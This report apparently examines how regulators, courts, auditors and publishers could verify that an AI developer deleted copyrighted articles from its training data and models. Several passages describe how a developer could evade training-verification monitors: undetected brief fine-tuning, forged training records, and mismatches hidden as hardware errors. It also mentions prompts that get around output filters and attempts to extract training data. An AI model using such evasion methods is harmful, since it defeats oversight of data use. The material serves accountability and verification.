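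| Do customers still get answers from the old model? | Yes, if a substantial share of answers come from it |
| Are the articles or the old model still in storage? | No |

Random samples can test reasonably well whether the declared dataset is mostly genuine, though they are a poor way to search for the articles. Once satisfied that the dataset is mostly genuine, a verifier can check every declared document by searching the committed dataset or using proofs of absence. The developer could still have trained on a few articles it did not declare.

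Fine-tuning on the 10,000 articles would rarely leave a trace because it is so quick. The articles contain about ten million tokens, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so one pass with a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is about 100 minutes of total chip time on modern AI chips at full speed. At Shavit's rate of one log every ten days, there is only a 0.7% chance that any chip would log a hash during that time, and an inspector would still have to choose that chip. Compute accounting would not help either, because the run uses a tiny share of the available chip-hours.

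A developer could pass every check and then fine-tune the new model on the articles, so the verifier would still need Chan and colleagues' comparison of the approved model with the one in use.

Monitoring could not show that the developer had destroyed models trained before monitoring began. Nobody recorded their training, and, as Shavit points out, people can copy a model's weights without leaving a trace.

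However, Cankaya's design could show whether the developer was still using the old model on monitored servers. The computers in the isolated room would rerun a random sample of requests on the approved new model and compare the answers. Cankaya considers a company with 200,000 GPUs that handles about 17 billion requests a day. If 3,000 random requests passed the check, the verifier could be 95% confident that the old model answered no more than 0.1% of them all. That might satisfy a government, but the model that the developer had promised to delete could still be answering up to 17 million requests a day.

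Checks on which version of a model is running are closer to practical use than checks on training. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the research organisation FAR.AI of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that proving which version is running appears feasible with current methods and commercially useful. The participants discussed extending such evidence to training as a direction for future research.

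### The July 2026 request and current pilots

Interest in these tools grew in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but they did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

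The statement concerns AI that speeds up its own development, not data deletion, but some of the tools would be useful for checking both. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists claims that states might want to check, including that a training run is using agreed code and data. A claim that the run leaves out certain data would be of this kind.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that taps the network of one rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes some of the rack's work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed with H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Both setups are tiny compared with the clusters that train leading models.

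David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judged in a blog post of 1 December 2026, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, that the technical tools for verifying AI workloads were not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training now would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and confirming the shutdown with inspectors and satellites, which no regulator would do to check a deletion request.

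Several problems that the designers list as unsolved would directly affect the publisher. Baker and colleagues want tests that recognise data designed to fool a partial re-run. A developer would use such data to forge a training record. Cankaya has not settled how the two sides should decide whether a failed check was a fault or an attempt to cheat.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite evidence that large computer systems make an unreported calculation error about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. The publisher's retraining would take 25 million GPU-hours at $2 each, so between 250 and 2,500 errors would occur by chance. A developer that kept all 10,000 articles would produce about 9,500 false steps, too many to attribute to hardware errors. If it kept only 100 articles, it could plausibly claim that the mismatches were hardware errors.

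## What regulators, courts and civil society could check

Most ways of checking a removal require something only the developer can provide, such as its corpus, its saved model states or access to its servers. The main exceptions are planted markers and questions to a chatbot. So before choosing a method, the publisher has to find someone with the right to use it. At present, the outsiders allowed to enter a data centre, those allowed to search a private corpus and those who care about newspaper articles are mostly different people.

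### Data protection authorities

Each EU country has an authority that enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law that establishes the right to erasure. Under Article 58, the authority can demand information from a company, audit it, examine the personal data it holds, and enter its premises to inspect equipment. In principle, these powers give the authority all five levels of access. It can also order the company to erase data or stop using it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

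The ICO has similar powers in the UK. It can require a company to let ICO staff enter its premises, inspect documents and equipment, and watch it process personal data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added powers to summon people for interviews and to make the company pay for a report by an approved expert.

British law is also stricter about reckless answers than American perjury law. Someone who replies to a formal ICO demand for information commits an offence if they recklessly make a statement that is false in an important respect. An executive who suspects that nobody searched the backup drives, but tells the ICO that the data is gone, could be guilty without knowing that this was false. However, the only punishment is a fine.

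These powers cover only personal data. A person named in the publisher's articles could ask the developer to erase information about them and complain to the authority if it refused, but the publisher can't use data protection law to enforce its copyright. Authorities also struggle with companies that have no offices in their territory. The Dutch authority fined Clearview AI, the American face recognition company, €30.5 million in 2024, and noted that earlier fines from other authorities did not seem to have changed the company's conduct.

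### Opinion 28/2024 on personal data in models

A request to erase personal data applies to the model itself only if the model contains personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said in Opinion 28/2024 that authorities should decide case by case whether a model contains personal data. It rejected the general claim, sometimes made by developers, that models hold only numbers.

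Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the data of people in the training set directly from the model or obtain it, on purpose or by accident, by querying the model. The authority has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The EDPB suggests that authorities look at how the developer chose and cleaned its data, how it trained the model, and how well it tested the result. The tests the EDPB lists include membership inference, attempts to make the model repeat training data, and attempts to reconstruct that data from the model. The EDPB does not set a pass mark for any of them.

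Without a pass mark, a developer could benefit from submitting a clean result from a weak membership test. But the opinion tells authorities to consider the quality of the tests as well as the results, so an authority could ask how many people the same test flags in a model known to have memorised their data.

The opinion also gives the developer a reason to produce better evidence. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures to anonymize the model, it may conclude that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance. The authority can reach that conclusion without anyone proving that the data is still in the model. This is a considerable advantage over a lawsuit, where the accuser usually has to prove it.

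An authority that finds unlawful training can order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is impossible, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model, as long as this is proportionate.

Authorities disagree about whether there is a less drastic remedy than retraining or deleting a model. The EDPB's opinion refers to machine unlearning as a way to remove data from models, whereas the ICO considered it unproven in practice, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation* (2025). Most of the arguments the ICO received about unlearning pointed to its theoretical use. Civil society groups also told the ICO that users can easily get around output filters with the right prompts. An authority that trusts neither unlearning nor filters can order little except retraining or deletion.

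For sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, European authorities may accept a filter on the model's output. *Mind the gap*, an article by the data protection lawyer Jameson, describes the EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping. The EDPB accepts that a developer cannot always tell whether it will collect sensitive data, even if it filters what it scrapes. Incidental collection might be exempt from the usual prohibition if, among other conditions, the developer did not intend it and takes measures to prevent the data from spreading. An authority that applied this rule would mainly have to check whether the model repeats the data.

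Developers may also reply that they cannot find a particular person in their corpus. Data protection law relaxes some duties for organisations that cannot identify people in their data, but the ICO does not want developers to rely on this broadly. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series*, developers must demonstrate that they cannot identify the person and let the person supply more information. If the person supplies the web address of a page about them, the developer can search for it and an inspector can check the search.

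### The ICO's review of ten developers

The ICO has used its influence over developers more than its power to inspect them. On 8 October 2026 it announced that ten companies had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to do so:

- Amazon
- Anthropic
- Apple
- Cohere
- DeepSeek
- Google
- Meta
- Microsoft
- OpenAI
- Stability AI

Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO set up the programme in 2025 and chose companies by their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of higher-risk training data. It also chose an eleventh company, xAI, but paused that part of the work when it opened a formal investigation into xAI's chatbot Grok.

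Most of the changes concern what the companies tell people. Anthropic now explains in its privacy policy for non-users why it processes personal data at each stage of developing a model, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. Apple promised to add details of its safety measures and exclusion filters to its privacy documents. If Apple describes those filters precisely enough, an inspector could test them on sample pages.

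The ICO also expects developers to let people exercise their rights and to show that their safeguards materially reduce risk (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). It is worried about evidence that people can extract training data from models, because data scraped from the web may include passwords and the keys programs use to log in to other services.

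The ICO is monitoring whether the companies keep their promises. Stan, Poireault and Privacy Laws & Business don't mention the ICO's staff searching a training corpus or testing a model. Comparing a company's new privacy policy with its promise is easy, but it doesn't show whether the company removed a person from its data.

The ICO accepts that it is still unclear how people can get their details removed from a model already trained on them, according to a blog post from an advisory firm (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). Privacy Laws & Business reports that the regulator said current training methods "present technical challenges when it comes to complying with UK data protection law" and has raised the matter with the government. As a result, a developer can fail to remove someone's data from a model without standing out from its competitors.

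### The European Commission

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand documents about a model, including where the training data came from and how the developer selected it. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and can ask for access to the source code. It can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer, including for giving misleading information, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

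The Commission could therefore learn a lot about the developer's retraining, although the AI Act's provisions on these models do not mention entering a developer's premises, a power that data protection authorities have. The act also does not give anyone a right to have their data removed, and according to its recitals, the Commission's AI Office should not check the training data work by work for copyright infringement. The Commission might still act if a developer's documents about its data turned out to be false.

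The act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Those with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. The Commission's template asks developers to name the large public datasets they used and to describe data from other sources, such as their own users. For pages they scraped themselves, they must list the 10% of web domains from which they took the most content. Smaller companies can list fewer.

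The publisher would probably be on that list. If the corpus of a billion documents came from ten million websites, the average site supplied 100 documents. At most 1% of sites can have supplied 100 times that many, so a site that supplied 10,000 articles of typical length must be in the top 10%. The publisher could check that its site appears in the summary for the old model and not in the summary for the new one.

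If the site is still listed after the developer claims to have removed everything, the publisher has good grounds for a complaint. The site's disappearance from the list is much weaker evidence of removal, because the developer might have kept a few hundred articles, which could be too few to reach the top 10%, or taken the articles from Common Crawl and named only Common Crawl. The summary also lists domains, not articles, so the publisher couldn't use it to identify copies on other sites.

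### Government evaluators in the United States

US federal law gives no regulator comparable powers over AI developers. The FTC can investigate a company and demand records under an order, as it did with Everalbum, but it has to open a case first.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article from the news site Transformer, describes proposals in Congress that would change this. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

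An evaluator who works in the building could notice things that a visitor would miss, such as engineers mentioning a model that the company had promised to delete, or a team still using it to write synthetic data. But the draft mainly covers dangerous AI systems, so evaluators might have no mandate to look into a newspaper's deletion request. The newspaper would need Congress to give evaluators that mandate, or at least to let them pass on what they happened to find. Evaluators who work alongside the same engineers for years may also become reluctant to accuse them of lying.

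### California's audits of data brokers

California's Delete Act already schedules independent checks of deletion, but it covers data brokers rather than AI developers. Data brokers are companies that sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Californians can send one deletion request to all registered brokers through a state website. Since August 2026, brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days and delete the requesters' information.

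The website gives brokers hashes of people's details, such as email addresses and phone numbers. Each broker puts its records into a standard format, hashes them and looks for matches. A broker that fails to delete data faces a penalty of $200 per request per day. If it ignored 10,000 requests for 30 days, it could owe $60 million. An AI developer could owe about as much for a single violation of an FTC order that continued for three years.

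From January 2028, each broker must also have an independent auditor check its compliance every three years. If the auditor checked a random sample of 300 requests and found that the broker had ignored none, it could conclude that the broker ignored at most about 1% of all requests, though only in the databases that the broker discloses.

The law also requires brokers to keep deleting newly collected information about the same people, so they have to keep track of whom to exclude. An AI developer has the same problem because it could remove the publisher's articles today and collect them again in next month's crawl. A single certificate would not reveal this.

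Most AI developers are not data brokers, because they do not sell the personal information they train on. Extending these audits to AI developers would mainly help check stored files. An auditor can find a broker's record by matching an email address or phone number, but would have to find an article by its text. Still, an auditor who checked the files against the publisher's list of hashes every year could catch a developer that had forgotten a dataset or collected the articles again.

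### Experts in copyright lawsuits

Plaintiffs in American lawsuits have obtained the deepest access to private training data so far. Each side can make the other hand over relevant evidence through a process called discovery. Authors and newspapers suing OpenAI used it to inspect the company's training data.

In September 2024, the authors and OpenAI agreed on rules for inspecting the training data. The authors' lawyers and experts could examine it at OpenAI's office in San Francisco, on a secure computer without an internet connection. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and could not bring in recording devices. They could take notes but could not copy the training data into them.

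OpenAI gave The New York Times and other newspapers two virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on someone else's hardware, to search for their articles. In November 2024 the newspapers' lawyers told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could not use it to work out where OpenAI had used their articles.

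The newspapers' lawyers wrote that they had no reason to think the erasure was intentional. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the newspapers had requested and denied that any files were lost. Either way, the experts were working on equipment that belonged to the company they were investigating. A court could let experts take away hashes of their results each evening, to expose any later changes.

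An expert with this kind of access can search for a newspaper's web addresses and for long runs of words from its articles. Searching by web address is quick but misses copies on other sites. Text searches find those copies but take more computing power, and the expert may have to write the search program without an internet connection. The expert can search only the datasets that the developer loads onto the machine.

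Courts can also demand evidence of how a developer made decisions. In 2022 OpenAI deleted two collections of pirated books, which it called books1 and books2. The authors who later sued wanted to know why, and in November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the deletion, including some exchanged with its lawyers. In the publisher's case, messages like these could reveal that engineers had kept a copy that no search of the declared datasets would find.

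In January 2026, a judge in the same litigation confirmed that OpenAI had to provide 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. An expert can search such a sample for passages from a newspaper's articles to estimate how often the model repeats them to ordinary users. If the publisher's expert searched 20 million random conversations with the new model and found no such passage, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 6.7 million conversations contained one. In a service with a billion conversations a day, up to 150 a day could still contain such a passage.

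This access is slow and expensive, and confidentiality rules usually prevent experts from sharing what they found with other data owners. It also comes too early to check a deletion, because plaintiffs inspect the data before any removal, to prove that the developer used their works. If they then settle, the case ends and they lose access just when the developer is supposed to delete the files. The plaintiffs in Bartz v. Anthropic negotiated a certificate of deletion but no inspection.

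### Civil society groups and data owners

Groups without legal powers can check a good deal when a developer publishes its data or models. *Infini-gram* (2024), a search engine built by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, can count how often any phrase occurs in collections of up to five trillion tokens. Its index lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. To find a phrase, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching five trillion positions this way takes about 43 steps.

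If the developer's corpus were open, a journalist could search it for a sentence from each of the 10,000 articles within minutes. Someone who had kept the old version could compare it with the new one and list everything that was removed, as people could with LAION-5B and its cleaned successor. These checks would cover only the published files, not any private copies.

A university laboratory can run the rank test and the relearning test without the developer's help if the model's weights are open. If it also saved the old weights, it can compare the model before and after removal. However, nobody can recall saved copies of the old weights, so they undermine the publisher's deletion request.

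With a closed model, civil society groups can often do little more than try to extract the articles, and the developer may object even to that. When The New York Times showed that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles, OpenAI replied in court that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had used deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. An extraction that took only a few attempts would be harder to dismiss. Groups that test models also risk losing their accounts, so a law or contract that protected good-faith testing would help.

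Data owners can check their own websites' server logs, which developers cannot edit, to see which crawlers requested which pages. If a developer promises to remove a publisher's articles and its crawler fetches them again a month later, the publisher can ask why. But a crawler can hide its identity, and the logs do not show visits to other sites that carry the same articles.

### Who can check which claim

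| Outsider | Access now | Claim of removal it can check | Remaining doubt | Record or power that would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK data protection authorities | Documents, interviews, premises and equipment, for personal data only | The developer deleted the files; the model no longer repeats a person's data | Data centres abroad and no agreed test for models | Help from foreign regulators; dataset commitments from before the request |
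| European Commission | Documents, the model and possibly its source code | The model no longer repeats the data; to some extent, that it no longer depends on it | No search for individual works | Training records that list each document |
| US government evaluators (proposed) | None | Possibly all three | The draft is not law and may not cover deletion | A mandate to check deletion claims |
| California's auditors | Data brokers' records, from 2028 | The broker deleted the files | Undisclosed databases; most AI developers are exempt | The same audits for training corpora |
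| Experts in lawsuits | Datasets, internal messages and samples of conversations, if a court orders it | The developer deleted the files from the datasets shown; the model no longer repeats them | Undisclosed datasets; access may end before deletion | A second inspection after removal |
| Civil society groups | Open corpora, open weights and chat windows | The files are gone from an open corpus; an open model no longer depends on the data or repeats it | Private copies and weak tests | Probabilities from closed models; legal protection for testing |
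| The publisher | Its own articles, canaries and server logs, and a chat window | The model no longer repeats the articles | Filters can hide what the model has kept | Probabilities from the model before and after removal |

### What the publisher could arrange

A copyright lawsuit would give the publisher the best chance of searching the developer's corpus. The publisher should ask for two searches with the same program, one before the removal and one after. Suppose the first search finds the 10,000 articles and 3,000 copies from other sites. The second should find none of the articles, and none of the copies if the developer agreed to remove them too. Because the program found these documents the first time, its failure to find them again is good evidence that they are no longer in that corpus.

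The expert could make the second search harder to manipulate by adding 20 harmless test documents to the copy of the corpus on the inspection machine. If the program finds all 20, it is probably working properly. The developer would also have to show that it trained the new model on this corpus, for example by letting the expert re-run about 50 randomly chosen training steps. American courts can appoint a neutral expert for this, and the developer may be more willing to give its saved model states to that expert than to someone the publisher pays.

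If the two sides settle, the publisher should write the second search into the agreement and ask the court to keep the power to enforce it. The publisher could also ask for another search a year later, in case a new crawl collects the articles again. A developer that intends to comply gives up little by agreeing, since it has already built the inspection machine and the expert has signed the confidentiality agreement.

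A small website with 50 articles probably could not afford any of this. It might join a group lawsuit, in which one expert could search for thousands of owners' works at once. A person who wants a single page about themselves removed would do better to complain to a data protection authority, which costs nothing and can lead to an inspection. The authority has the power to search the corpus for that page, but it has no reliable way to tell whether the model still retains information from it.
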